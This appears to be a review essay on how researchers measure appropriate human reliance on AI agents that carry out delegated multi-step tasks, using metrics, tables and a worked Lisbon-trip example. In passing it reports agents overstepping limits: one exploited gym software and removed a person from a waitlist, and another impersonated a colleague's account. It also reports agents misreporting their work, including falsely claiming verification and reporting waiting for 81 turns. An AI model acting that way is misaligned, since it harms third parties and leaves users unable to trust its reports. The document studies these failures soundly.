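# Measuring appropriate reliance when people delegate multi-step tasks to AI agents

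## From accepting advice to delegating a workflow

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that takes a goal from a person and carries out a series of actions to reach it, such as searching websites, editing files, filling in forms and making payments. Delegation means giving an agent a goal and letting it choose and carry out the workflow, the full sequence of steps from goal to result. People who delegate must decide how far to rely on the agent, an old problem with automation. They can rely on it too much and accept its errors, or too little and do work it could have done well. Researchers call behaviour that avoids both mistakes appropriate reliance. They have mostly measured it by showing people one AI recommendation at a time and recording whether they accept it. That procedure does not fit well when an agent performs twenty actions before its user looks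 at any of them.

Delegation is becoming more common. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic analysis in which the share of interactions where users delegated a task rose from 27% in January 2025 to 39% in August 2025. Much of the delegated work is mundane. In a study of Perplexity's Comet browser, reported by The Indian Express in August 2026, users had the browser's agent edit documents, search for products and manage account settings, more often for personal use than for their jobs. Those users were early adopters, so the pattern may not hold for other users.

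### Trust, reliance, misuse and disuse

Reliance is a behaviour: a person relies on an AI system when she lets its output or action determine what happens, whether or not she trusts it. Trust is an attitude, which Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, defined as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability, where the agent could be a machine or another person. They adopted a model from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein in which beliefs about the system shape an attitude, which shapes an intention, which leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent that last step. An operator who trusts the automation may have no time to switch it on, or setting it up may take more effort than it saves. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, add the reverse case of a person who has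 little trust in a system but has to rely on it anyway.

A questionnaire about trust cannot replace a record of what people did. Lee and See report that Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) used a "complacency" scale to measure people's general tendency to trust automation. In the condition where the automation's reliability stayed constant, people with high complacency scores detected 53.4% of its failures, while people with low scores detected 18.7%. In that condition, a researcher who used the scale as a proxy for careless monitoring would have identified the wrong group as careless.

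The vocabulary for bad reliance comes from Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 review of how people use automation. Misuse is over-reliance, which shows up as monitoring failures or biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation. A third term, abuse, refers to designers and managers automating a function without regard for the effect on the people who work with it. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who let the ship drift off course for 24 hours after its automated navigation malfunctioned, until it ran aground. Their example of disuse is paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

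According to Parasuraman and Riley, false alarms are a common cause of disuse because designers forget how rare the target event is. If a fault occurs once in 1,000 checks, and an alarm catches 99% of faults but also goes off in 1% of normal checks, about ten of every eleven alarms will be false, and operators will learn to ignore the alarm.

AI researchers now mostly use the terms over-reliance and under-reliance, which mean relying on a system more or less than its reliability and the stakes justify. Lee and See had already warned that treating reliance as all-or-nothing was a simplification. They also distinguished trust in a whole system from trust in its separate functions, a distinction they called functional specificity. This matters more with an agent that searches, compares, writes and pays, because a user may have good reason to trust its searches but no reason to trust it with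 payments.

### The advice experiment

The standard laboratory procedure for measuring reliance comes from research on how people take advice from one another. In this procedure, which psychologists call the judge-advisor system, a judge has a question to answer, an advisor offers an opinion, and the judge decides what to do with it. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins et al., 2025) traces its move into AI research, where such studies surged around 2020. The advisor in these studies is typically a model that outputs a single label.

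In a study of appropriate reliance, a participant might read a hotel review and say whether it is genuine or fake. The screen then shows the AI's verdict, sometimes with an explanation, and the participant keeps or changes the first answer. The researchers, who know whether the review is genuine, record the first answer, the advice and the final answer. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 asked for an answer before showing the advice. Twenty recruited novices and seven simulated the AI, so the evidence is largely about laypeople doing tasks set by experimenters. In every view of reliance that Raees and Papangelis found, the human makes the final decision.

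A participant's first answer, given before seeing the AI's advice, lets researchers detect the advice's influence. If the participant already thought a review was fake and the AI also calls it fake, the final answer gives no information about reliance, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) states. Researchers can see a change of mind only when the participant's first answer differs from the AI's. The switch rate, the share of initial disagreements in which the person moves to the AI's answer, therefore depends on the first answer. So do relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR), which separate good switches from bad ones. The agreement rate, the share of final decisions that match the advice, doesn't use the first answer, so it counts coincidental agreement as reliance.

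### An agent books a trip

Suppose a traveller has to attend a conference in Lisbon. With an AI that only advises, she picks a flight, asks for a recommendation and may change her pick. With an agent, she types one request (arrive by Thursday noon, return on Saturday, hotel within walking distance, under 900 euros) and supplies her card details. The agent compares fares, buys a ticket, reserves a room, orders an airport transfer and sends her a summary.

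She never chose a flight herself, so she has no initial choice to compare with the agent's. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, assume that people can make their own prediction about every case, and define reliance only over the cases where that prediction differs from the AI's. The Lisbon trip has no such cases. An experimenter could create some by having her plan the trip first, but then she would do much of the work she wanted to delegate. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a related difficulty with chatbots, where influence builds up over many exchanges and researchers struggle to find one moment when the user accepts or rejects anything.

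The steps also depend on one another. If the agent misreads the conference date and buys a ticket for the following week, the room and transfer it books to match the ticket will be for the wrong week too. Those two bookings are correct when each is checked against the step before, but none of the three gets her to the conference. In an experiment with hotel reviews, by contrast, the correct answer for the fourth review is the same whatever happened on the third.

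She doesn't see most of the work, and the summary may leave out the refundable fare that the agent passed over. Mittal and colleagues argue that a person who delegates a task also hands over discretion about how to do it, because a short instruction cannot settle every detail. They presented 73 experienced users with scenarios in which agents departed from users' expectations. Participants considered the failures they rated as more severe harder to notice, but the study did not test whether people would catch them.

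The Indian Express described an extreme case in which an Australian man asked an agent to help him move up the waitlist for a gym class. The agent exploited vulnerabilities in the gym's software, made reservations weeks before bookings opened and removed a person ahead of him from the list. It did well if judged only by his place in the queue. Mittal and colleagues cite work by Pochampally and colleagues on "delegation regret", which found that users often regretted delegating when the agent had overstepped its authority, even if the final output counted as a success.

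Finally, the traveller commits before she sees any output, whereas a judge in the advice experiment reads the advice before deciding. By the time the traveller has something to read, the agent may have bought a ticket she cannot return. She has to decide whether to delegate based on how reliable she expects the agent to be, which is a different skill from telling a good recommendation from a bad one.

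According to *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), in most earlier studies people made the decisions and the AI assisted on tasks that researchers selected. One exception it cites is a study in which 248 participants used a language-model agent as a daily assistant for tasks such as booking flights and making online payments. The quality of the agent's plan and the user's involvement in carrying it out affected both trust and team performance.

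### Four choices in one delegation

The traveller makes at least four choices: whether to delegate, how much to hand over, how closely to supervise, and whether to accept the result. Each is an act of reliance. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) also treats delegation as a sequence of decisions. Several of the dimensions it uses to classify delegated tasks are relevant to these four choices. They include how much autonomy the agent gets, whether monitoring is continuous, periodic or triggered by events, how hard it is to verify the outcome, and whether anyone can reverse the effects. The paper also points out that good calibration requires the delegator to know her own ability, since she could do the job herself.

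| Choice | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to delegate | Giving the agent a trip with visa rules that it usually gets wrong | Spending an evening on a simple flight that the agent books reliably |
| How much to hand over | Supplying a card with no spending limit | Letting the agent search, then typing every detail into the airline's form |
| How closely to supervise | Looking away while the agent buys a non-refundable ticket | Approving every search and every click |
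| Whether to accept the result | Filing the confirmation unread | Rebooking a correct itinerary from scratch |

The benefit of delegating is most easily lost in supervision. Mittal and colleagues open their paper with a Reddit user who "babysits" most of the agent's actions and finds that this takes several times longer than doing the task alone. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of agentic AI, likewise warns that requiring confirmation for every action can eliminate the value of delegating. *Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes the opposite danger, that people who offload work disengage from the output. It recommends verifying selectively and taking back control when the output does not match expectations.

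A person can rely on an agent both too much and too little during the same task. The traveller might hand over the whole booking, including her card, then approve forty prompts about search filters and never open the confirmation. She would be relying too much when she hands over the card and when she skips the confirmation, and too little while she supervises the search. A single score that averaged these choices could make her look well calibrated. The common definition of over-reliance that Ibrahim and colleagues quote already covers two of them, since it includes adopting a wrong output and delegating when one should not.

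### Three standards of "appropriate"

Researchers need a standard to call any of these choices over-reliance. The literature has three, and the same choice can count as over-reliance under one but not another.

Under one standard, a person relies appropriately on an AI if she follows it when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, call this outcome-graded reliance. Ten of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review use this standard, and it remains in use. In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right in 75% of trials, and appropriate reliance rose from 61.8% of trials with plain advice to 66.9% with the most detailed advice and explanations. The paper's breakdown shows that the conditions differed in how often participants followed the AI, not in how well they told good advice from bad. A participant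 who always followed the AI would have scored 75%, more than any group did.

Fok and Weld object that nobody can apply this standard until the outcome is known. They ask whether it was inappropriate to see the best doctor in the world if the outcome was unlucky. They also imagine two identical loan applications on which the AI gives the same advice. One borrower repays and the other defaults, so under the standard, following the advice is appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, although nothing distinguished them beforehand.

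Guo and colleagues point to a contradiction. When people with AI help do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, they seem to rely on the AI too little. Yet when researchers sort the errors by this standard, most of the loss comes from accepting wrong advice, which counts as relying on the AI too much.

**The AI was better than the person.** Fok and Weld prefer "strategy-graded" reliance, which is appropriate when one should expect the AI to outperform the human. If a person is right 60% of the time and the AI 99.999%, it is appropriate for an unsure person to follow the AI, even in the one case in 100,000 where it fails. For the Lisbon trip, this means comparing the agent's chance of booking it correctly with the traveller's. Fok and Weld add that much depends on what information the expectation is based on. It can include details of the particular case as well as overall track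 records, as when experienced photographers override a camera's automatic exposure in snow. A researcher who tests the agent and the user on the same tasks will know their success rates far better than the user did.

**Under one definition, reliance is appropriate when the person makes the best choice given what they could know beforehand.** Guo and colleagues compare people with a hypothetical rational decision-maker who sees the same case, knows how accurate the person and the AI tend to be, and picks the recommendation with the higher expected payoff. People over-rely if they follow the AI more often than this decision-maker would. Guo and colleagues measure errors by the payoff lost, so a wrong pick between two nearly equal recommendations counts as a small loss. For delegation, the comparison can also include the time saved, the stakes, and options such as letting the agent search but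 leaving payment to the traveller.

Two invented trips show how the standards can lead to different judgments. On the first, the traveller delegates a rail tour of four countries. She knows from seeing the agent handle such tours that it gets about four in ten right, while she would get eight in ten right herself. She delegates anyway and checks nothing, and every connection works. On the second trip, she delegates a plain return flight on a ticket that she can change for free. The agent has booked 98 of its last 100 such flights correctly, while she would get about 95 in 100 right. But the airline has redesigned its booking page overnight without notice. The agent succeeds only half the time on the new page, and it books her flight for the wrong day.

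| Standard | Rail tour (lucky) | Return flight (unlucky) |
|---|---|---|
| The AI output was right | Appropriate | Over-reliance |
| The AI was better than the person | Over-reliance | Over-reliance |
| Best choice given what she could know | Over-reliance | Appropriate |

If the airline had not changed its page, the agent would also have been more likely than she was to get the flight right, and delegating it would have been a mistake only under the standard based on the output.

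The standards also require different data. Judging by the output requires only an answer key, which may be one reason the practice has lasted. Comparing the agent with the person requires a success rate for each on that kind of task. Judging the traveller by what she could have known also requires a record of what she had seen of the agent before she typed her request, which the booking log does not contain.

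## Agreement and switch rates for single recommendations

Researchers can compute five common measures of reliance from an answer key and a record of each participant's first answer, the AI's advice and the participant's final answer. Experimenters still collect data in this form, as *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) did with predictions about people based on their profiles.

### Five formulas

Suppose two users, Ana and Ben, make the same 100 yes-or-no decisions with an AI that is right in 80 of them, and that their first answers are identical. Those first answers differ from the AI's in 36 cases, of which the AI is right in 24 and the users are right in 12. In the other 64 cases, they agree with the AI (correctly in 56, wrongly in 8) and keep their answers. Without the AI, each would have got 68 right.

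Ana and Ben each switch to the AI's answer 24 times. Ana switches in 18 of the 24 cases where the AI is right and in 6 of the 12 where it is wrong. Ben switches in exactly the 24 cases where the AI is right.

| Measure | Formula | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Final decisions that match the AI's advice ÷ all decisions | 88/100 = 88% | 88/100 = 88% |
| Switch rate | Switches to the AI's answer ÷ initial disagreements | 24/36 = 67% | 24/36 = 67% |
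| Accuracy under initial disagreement | Correct final decisions after an initial disagreement ÷ initial disagreements | 24/36 = 67% | 36/36 = 100% |
| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | Switches from a wrong first answer to correct advice ÷ cases with a wrong first answer and correct advice | 18/24 = 0.75 | 24/24 = 1 |
| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | Correct first answers kept against wrong advice ÷ cases with a correct first answer and wrong advice | 6/12 = 0.5 | 12/12 = 1 |

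Ana finishes with 80 correct decisions and Ben with 92, yet their agreement and switch rates are the same. Neither rate depends on who was right. Accuracy under initial disagreement does distinguish them, but Ana's 67% is the same as the score of someone who switched every time, who would also be right in 24 of the 36 disagreements.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed RAIR and RSR as a pair to separate the two kinds of disagreement. The person who always switches has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, compared with Ana's 0.75 and 0.5. In this example, the number of correct final decisions is 56 + 24 × RAIR + 12 × RSR, so an increase in RAIR adds twice as many correct decisions as the same increase in RSR.

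The sum of RAIR and RSR also gives a quick check for guesswork. Someone who switches with the same probability whether the AI is right or wrong, say 70% of the time, will have a RAIR of about 0.7 and an RSR of about 0.3. The two add up to 1 at any rate of blind switching. Ana's add up to 1.25, so she can partly tell good advice from bad, but not well enough to outperform the AI alone. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only when the person with the AI outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone, which is true of Ben but not Ana.

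### Eight combinations and three views

The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. Researchers have labelled these combinations in three ways, which Raees and Papangelis call the traditional, appropriateness and dominance views. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) had earlier set the labels side by side. The last two columns below sort Ana's and Ben's 100 decisions.

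| First answer, advice, final answer | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, wrong, wrong | Over-reliance | Left out | Detrimental reliance | 8 | 8 |
| Wrong, wrong, right | Appropriate | Left out | Beneficial under-reliance | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, right, wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance | 6 | 0 |
| Wrong, right, right | Appropriate | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance | 18 | 24 |
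| Right, wrong, wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance | 6 | 0 |
| Right, wrong, right | Appropriate | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance | 6 | 12 |
| Right, right, wrong | Under-reliance | Left out | Detrimental under-reliance | 0 | 0 |
| Right, right, right | Appropriate | Left out | Beneficial reliance | 56 | 56 |

The traditional labels depend only on the advice and the final answer. If the AI calls a fake hotel review genuine, a participant who thought it was genuine all along counts as over-reliant, and so does one who had spotted the fake but changed her mind after seeing the advice. Schemmer and colleagues object that leading someone to abandon a correct answer is very different, above all ethically, from giving wrong advice to someone who could not have solved the case anyway. Ben never gives up a correct answer, yet eight of his cases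 still count as over-reliance under the traditional view.

Under the appropriateness view, researchers discard the four combinations in which the first answer and the advice match, because an unchanged answer then shows nothing about reliance. Schemmer and colleagues doubt that abandoning an answer the AI has just confirmed counts as reliance. They call it collaboration when the first answer and the advice are both wrong but the final decision is right. The numerators and denominators of RAIR and RSR come from the other four combinations.

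The dominance view comes from *AI Shall Have No Dominion* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023), which set out to measure an AI system's influence on human judgment. The paper calls the harmful part of that influence automation bias and the helpful part algorithm appreciation. It labels all eight combinations, and some of the labels are odd. For example, "beneficial over-reliance" means switching from a wrong answer to correct advice, which is not over-reliance in the ordinary sense.

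Instead of proportions, the dominance view uses odds ratios. For automation bias, let O be the number of correct answers given up for wrong advice, S the number of correct answers kept against wrong advice, and N the number of decisions:

Automation bias = [O ÷ (N − O)] ÷ [S ÷ (N − S)]

A value above 1 means people gave in to wrong advice more often than they resisted it. Ana gave in six times and resisted six times, so her value is 1. A second ratio, for correct advice, compares wrong answers kept with wrong answers corrected. Ana's value is (6 ÷ 94) ÷ (18 ÷ 82), or 0.29, and a value below 1 means she usually took the correction. Ben's value is zero for both ratios.

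In *Under what influence* (2026), Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues applied these ratios and several others to four medical studies with 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions. Clinicians' final decisions matched the AI's in up to 81% of cases. But in the study of MRI scans, the second ratio was 6.94, meaning that clinicians who started out wrong mostly stayed wrong after seeing the AI's correct answer. The paper calls this self-anchoring bias, but the data don't establish bias, since a clinician may keep a wrong answer because she considered the advice carefully and found it unconvincing.

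Published rates with the same name can be hard to compare because researchers use different denominators. Ana accepted 14 of the AI's 20 wrong recommendations, so her over-reliance is 70% by one common formula. Another formula gives 50%, because she gave up 6 of the 12 correct answers that the AI contradicted. The formula in Raees and Papangelis's appendix divides those six by all 36 initial disagreements and gives 17%. Switch rates vary for the same reason. Campagner and colleagues divide by initial disagreements in one table and by all recommendations in another, which would make Ana's rate either 67% or 24%. They give the usual formula for RSR in a table, but a misprint in Raees and Papangelis's appendix makes RSR equal 1 for everybody.

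### What the paired scores add

Schemmer and colleagues tried out RAIR and RSR on 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Half saw only the AI's verdict, and the other half also saw highlights on the words that most influenced it. The AI was 86% accurate overall, but the researchers chose each participant's 16 reviews so that it was right about eight and wrong about eight.

With the highlights, RAIR rose from 29.59% to 38.87%, a borderline significant difference (p = 0.05), while RSR changed little, from 71.87% to 69.45%. Schemmer and colleagues interpreted the high RSR among people who saw plain verdicts as a sign that they could recognise wrong advice. But the RAIR casts doubt on this. These participants switched to wrong advice about 28% of the time and to correct advice about 30% of the time. They were reluctant to switch at all, which produces a high RSR even in people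 who can't tell correct advice from wrong. With the highlights, the gap between the two switch rates grew to about eight points, which is better evidence that people could tell the difference than either score alone.

A pooled score can rise even when people show no improvement in overriding wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, adding explanations raised the share of trials with appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on the form of the advice. But participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

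Scoring reliance on correct and wrong advice separately can also reveal harm. Casolin and colleagues gave 274 participants explanations based on important features, similar examples, or both. None improved any form of reliance compared with advice without explanations. Explanations with examples were associated with more reliance on wrong advice, even though they seemed to make the AI's predictions easier to interpret.

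### Metrics in 22 studies

Researchers have adopted these measures unevenly. Of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review, ten take the traditional view, ten the appropriateness view and two the dominance view.

| Measure | Studies that used it |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of final decisions | 16 |
| Over-reliance | 13 |
| RAIR | 10 |
| RSR | 9 |
| Under-reliance | 8 |
| Agreement rate | 8 |
| Switch rate | 8 (the appendix lists 7) |
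| Accuracy under initial disagreement | 5 |

These counts understate how often researchers use agreement and switch rates. Raees and Papangelis excluded studies that measured reliance only through accuracy, agreement or switching, because these measures do not show whether the reliance was appropriate.

Twenty of the studies collected a first answer, so most could have computed RAIR and RSR. Most participants were novices, and about 45% of the studies set tasks unrelated to participants' expertise. This matters especially for RAIR, whose denominator consists of cases that people get wrong on their own. A crowd worker's mistakes about loan applications may be very different from a loan officer's, and the advice that corrects them may be easier or harder to recognise.

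### Where the formulas break under delegation

Four of the five formulas need a first answer, which the traveller who delegates her Lisbon trip to an agent never gives. The agreement rate can still be calculated, but it is no longer informative, because the agent's ticket is the final decision unless she cancels it. She would "agree" with nearly every booking, including those whose confirmation she never opened.

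She may also accept only part of the agent's work. She might keep the flight, swap the hotel and ask for a later transfer. Raees and Papangelis note that existing metrics mostly come from classification tasks with a fixed correct answer, which the output of generative AI often lacks. Ibrahim and colleagues call for new measures that work across several turns of conversation and for outputs of different sizes. One older measure, the weight of advice, allows for partial acceptance. It divides the change in a person's estimate by the difference between her first estimate and the advice. If she expects a fare of 300 euros, the AI says 400 and she settles on 350, the weight is 0.5. Campagner and colleagues point out that the measure is informative only for numbers, so it doesn't suit an itinerary. Researchers can instead judge each step of the agent's work as right or wrong, but they then have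 to deal with steps that depend on one another.

Even if the traveller did give first answers, few bookings would count toward her RSR if the agent were good. Suppose the agent books 98 of 100 simple flights correctly, she would book 95 correctly, and their mistakes are independent. She would be right and the agent wrong in about two of every 100 bookings, and only those count toward her RSR. Collecting ten such cases would take more than 500 bookings.

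Laboratory studies have a milder version of this problem. Participants in Schemmer and colleagues' experiment got about 55% of the reviews right on their own. If that held for the eight reviews with correct advice, each person had only three or four chances to contribute to RAIR, and one extra switch could move their score by 25 points or more. The average over a hundred people varies much less, so RAIR and RSR work better for comparing two versions of an interface than for judging one user. Campagner and colleagues point out that rates computed on a subset of cases have wider confidence intervals. Ana's RSR of 0.5 rests on 12 cases, so its 95% interval runs from roughly 0.25 to 0.75, while the interval for her agreement rate runs from about 80% to 93%.

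Another difficulty arises when the person and the agent are both wrong. Two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question must be the same, but two wrong travel bookings can differ. Suppose the traveller would have picked a hotel an hour from the conference, and the agent picks one that exceeds her budget. If she accepts the agent's hotel, the switch rate counts the switch, but RAIR and RSR leave it out because neither choice was right. Such cases are common on hard tasks. For the four-country rail tour, with the agent right four times in ten and the traveller eight times in ten, both would fail on 12 tours in 100 if their mistakes were independent. RAIR and RSR would also leave out a case where she combined two flawed plans into a good one, which may be the best thing a supervisor can do.

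### Asking for a first answer

Researchers could restore the missing denominators by having people plan the task before the agent starts, but this would add work and change how people behave. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) describes an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues on "cognitive forcing functions", which make people think before they accept advice. One was to show the AI's advice only after the person had made an initial decision. These techniques reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did. Deciding before seeing the advice is also the standard procedure for measuring reliance, so most of the evidence on over-reliance comes from people working under a condition that tends to lower it.

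People outside the laboratory are unlikely to work this way by choice. According to 4TU, a federation of Dutch technical universities, participants least liked the most effective of Buçinca and colleagues' techniques. Other laboratory precautions may add to the effect. *More Isn't Always Better* had participants pick out the features that the AI had highlighted, to make sure that they read the explanations. Few people would do this at home.

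With an agent the distortion would probably be larger. A traveller who has spent half an hour looking at fares knows what a reasonable ticket costs and which day the conference begins. If the agent books the wrong week, she is better able to notice than someone who typed one sentence and left the agent to work. Her RSR would therefore reflect preparation that few people do before delegating.

First answers are still useful for comparing two interfaces, because every participant has gone through the same preparation. But an interface that works by making people think first would look less helpful than it is, since the control group would be thinking first too. First answers are a poor basis for estimating how often people over-rely on agents in daily life.

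A sensible compromise is to ask a random subset of participants for a plan and let the others delegate straight away. Suppose that 10% of the planners end up with a wrong booking, compared with 16% of the others. The six-point difference estimates the effect of asking for a plan, and is a reason not to apply the planners' RAIR and RSR to the others, for whom neither can be calculated. A separate group that books trips without an agent would show how often people succeed alone, but not whether a particular traveller would have booked her own trip correctly.

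### Simulated users

Some researchers have tried replacing human participants with language models prompted to act like them. A model can be given the same task with and without a first answer, and nothing carries over from one run to the next. Models are also cheap enough to rerun whenever an interface changes. However, their choices may not resemble people's.

*Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) tested this against an earlier human study, Rel-A.I., in which 50 people saw a question and only the opening of an AI's answer, such as "I'm certain it's" or "I'm not sure it's". They then chose whether to use the AI's hidden answer or look up the answer themselves. This is closer to delegation than the usual advice experiment because people commit before they see the output. Rel-A.I. reported 15 reliance rates, one for each combination of five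 subjects and three levels of certainty.

Wang and Hu put the same 90 questions to seven open models, the smallest of which looked up every answer. Mistral Small came closest to the human reliance rates, but still differed from them by 22.5 percentage points on average. When the AI sounded certain about college mathematics, for instance, people relied on it 90.1% of the time, while Mistral Small did so 43.2% of the time.

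Mistral Small's estimates of the differences between subjects were also off, by 8.3 points on average, which makes them unreliable even for a researcher who only wants to know which conditions increase reliance. Wang and Hu calculated that a second human study of the same size would be off by about 3.5 points, and that assuming no difference between subjects would be off by 4.6. Giving the models varied personas did not solve the problem. For one model, Phi 3.5 mini, it cut the error in the overall rates from 37.8 to 20.0 points but raised the error in the differences from 10.3 to 17.2.

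The test's human benchmark is a single small study, and the 3.5-point figure comes from a statistical simulation, not an actual repeat. Wang and Hu also had to reconstruct which question went with which level of certainty. They tested no frontier model, so a stronger model might come closer to the human benchmark. To find out, researchers would need a human study that releases each participant's choices, and Rel-A.I. did not release them.

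## Scoring reliance on plans, steps and results

A user who delegates a task doesn't give their own answer before seeing the agent's, but researchers can still score reliance from the agent's log. They first have to decide what counts as a single item, then mark each item right or wrong and check whether the user accepted it.

### Cutting a workflow into units

*Offloading Score* (2026) defines a step as one or more actions that accomplish a distinguishable sub-goal. For the Lisbon trip, finding a flight that lands by Thursday noon would be one step, even if it took a dozen clicks. Where a conversation has no clear sub-goals, researchers can divide it into exchanges. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a study of novices solving problems with a chatbot, grouped user queries, chatbot replies and code changes into chunks and gave each chunk one label. A chunk counted as over-reliance if the user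 asked a question containing a misconception, the chatbot confirmed the misconception and the user then applied the faulty code.

For an agent's workflow, there are four units a researcher might score.

| Unit | What the researcher checks | What the traveller might wrongly accept |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Would these steps, done properly, meet the request? | A plan that never checks the conference dates |
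| Step | Did the agent do this step correctly? | A flight search for the wrong week |
| Evidence | Does the source support what the agent reported? | "Walking distance", copied from the hotel's own advert |
| Result | Does she have the trip she asked for? | A confirmation for the wrong week |

A run can pass when scored on one unit, such as its result, and fail on another, such as its steps. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes a research agent that named the correct essay but falsely claimed to have verified every constraint independently. When language models had to find the errors in that run, many found none, apparently because the final answer was right. An agent can also deliver a result whose errors lie in intermediate steps and don't show in the final response. *HANSEL* (2026), a tool that helps people check the work of web agents, addresses this problem. The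 96 runs collected for it average about 12 steps and five web pages each, which is a lot to check by hand.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched 12 employees of a large technology firm use a web agent called Magentic-UI. One participant used it to order a pizza with two side dishes. The participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items added to the cart, but the browser showed only two. A researcher who scored steps from the log alone would have made the same mistake.

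Results can be hard to score too, because people change their minds about what they want. One participant asked for all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site, got five of the six and decided that five was probably good enough. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues adjusted their criteria when users changed the task, which is fairer to the user but makes success rates harder to compare.

### Ten steps and one error

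Suppose the agent books the Lisbon trip in ten steps and asks for approval at each. It reads the request, looks up the conference dates, searches for flights, compares fares, buys a ticket, searches for hotels, reserves a room, orders a transfer, adds the trip to the traveller's calendar and sends a summary. At the second step it opens the wrong page and records dates that are a week too late. It does everything else correctly, given those dates, and the traveller approves all ten steps.

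A second, fussier traveller uses the same agent. She rejects the wrong dates, and the agent corrects them. She also rejects three correct steps, and the agent redoes them unnecessarily.

| Measure | Formula | Approves everything | Fussy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | Steps approved ÷ all steps | 10/10 = 100% | 6/10 = 60% |
| Correct decisions on steps | (Right steps approved + wrong steps rejected) ÷ all steps | 9/10 = 90% | 7/10 = 70% |
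| Errors caught | Wrong steps rejected ÷ wrong steps | 0/1 = 0% | 1/1 = 100% |
| Result | Did the trip meet the request? | No | Yes |

The traveller who ends up in Lisbon in the wrong week has the better score for decisions on steps. Her 90% is the agent's own accuracy, which anyone who approves every step will get, so it doesn't show whether she looked at them. Workflows can also fail often at this level of accuracy. If an agent gets each step right 90% of the time, errors are independent and any wrong step makes the workflow fail, it will complete only about 35% of ten-step workflows.

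The 90% also depends on judging each step by whether it follows correctly from the previous step's output. If the researcher judges the steps against the original request instead, every step from the second onwards is wrong because the agent searched, bought and reserved for the wrong week, so approval was right for only one of the ten steps. Both methods are defensible, but if a study doesn't state which one it used, its step accuracy for this task could be either 90% or 10%.

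The share of errors caught doesn't reward blind approval, but here there is only one error to catch, so the share can only be 0% or 100%. Researchers who want a steadier figure have to pool many runs or plant errors of their own.

### Weighting steps by consequence

One remedy is to give each step a weight that reflects how much damage an error there would do:

Weighted step score = total weight of the steps decided correctly ÷ total weight of all steps

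If the date lookup counts nine times as much as any other step, the traveller who approves everything scores 9/18, or 50%. The fussy traveller scores 15/18, or 83%, and now correctly ranks higher.

A single weight per step is still crude, because it treats missing an error and rejecting a correct step as equally bad. A traveller who rejects a correct date lookup wastes a minute, while one who accepts a wrong lookup loses the ticket and the room and misses the conference. Researchers can instead add up the losses. If booking the wrong week costs 600 euros and each needless rejection wastes a euro's worth of time, the traveller who accepts the wrong date loses 600 euros and the one who rejects three correct steps loses three.

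The number of steps can be a very poor guide to what matters. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was located. It renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent its question to somebody else and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Of its 98 actions, only the renaming and the misdirected message changed anything outside the agent. A user who approved every action would have made dozens of harmless decisions and two bad ones.

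A researcher can find the step that deserves the weight by asking whether correcting only that step would have made the result right. *FALAT* (2026), a method for tracing failures in agent runs, includes this test. It also separates the root cause from steps that pass the error on, steps that merely show it, and steps with a separate problem too minor to cause the failure. In the Lisbon run, the date lookup is the root cause and the ticket purchase passes the error on. FALAT uses a language model to judge what would have happened. Researchers could get more convincing evidence by correcting the step and rerunning the agent in a simulated environment. The test doesn't work when a run has two errors that would each cause failure on their own, because correcting only one would still leave the result wrong.

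Annotators can disagree even about which step caused a failure. Wang and colleagues had a language model, Claude, annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents, using a written protocol for finding the earliest fault whose consequences reached the failure. In 88 of these runs, people had already marked a decisive step, meaning one that would have avoided the failure if corrected. Claude placed the origin earlier in 37 of the 88. The fault typically entered 18% of the way through the run and became visible after another 67% of the run. In a ten-step booking, that would mean an error around step two that was not visible in the output until step eight or nine. The protocol favours early origins by design, but the gap still matters for scoring users, because a user who intervened several steps after the fault might have saved the run, and a score based only on her decision at the faulty step would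 not reflect that.

The traveller may not have been able to tell that the dates were wrong. In 72% of the failed runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. But a user may see only part of the log. If nothing on her screen contradicted the wrong dates, approving them was a mistake judged by the output, but may have been reasonable given what she could know.

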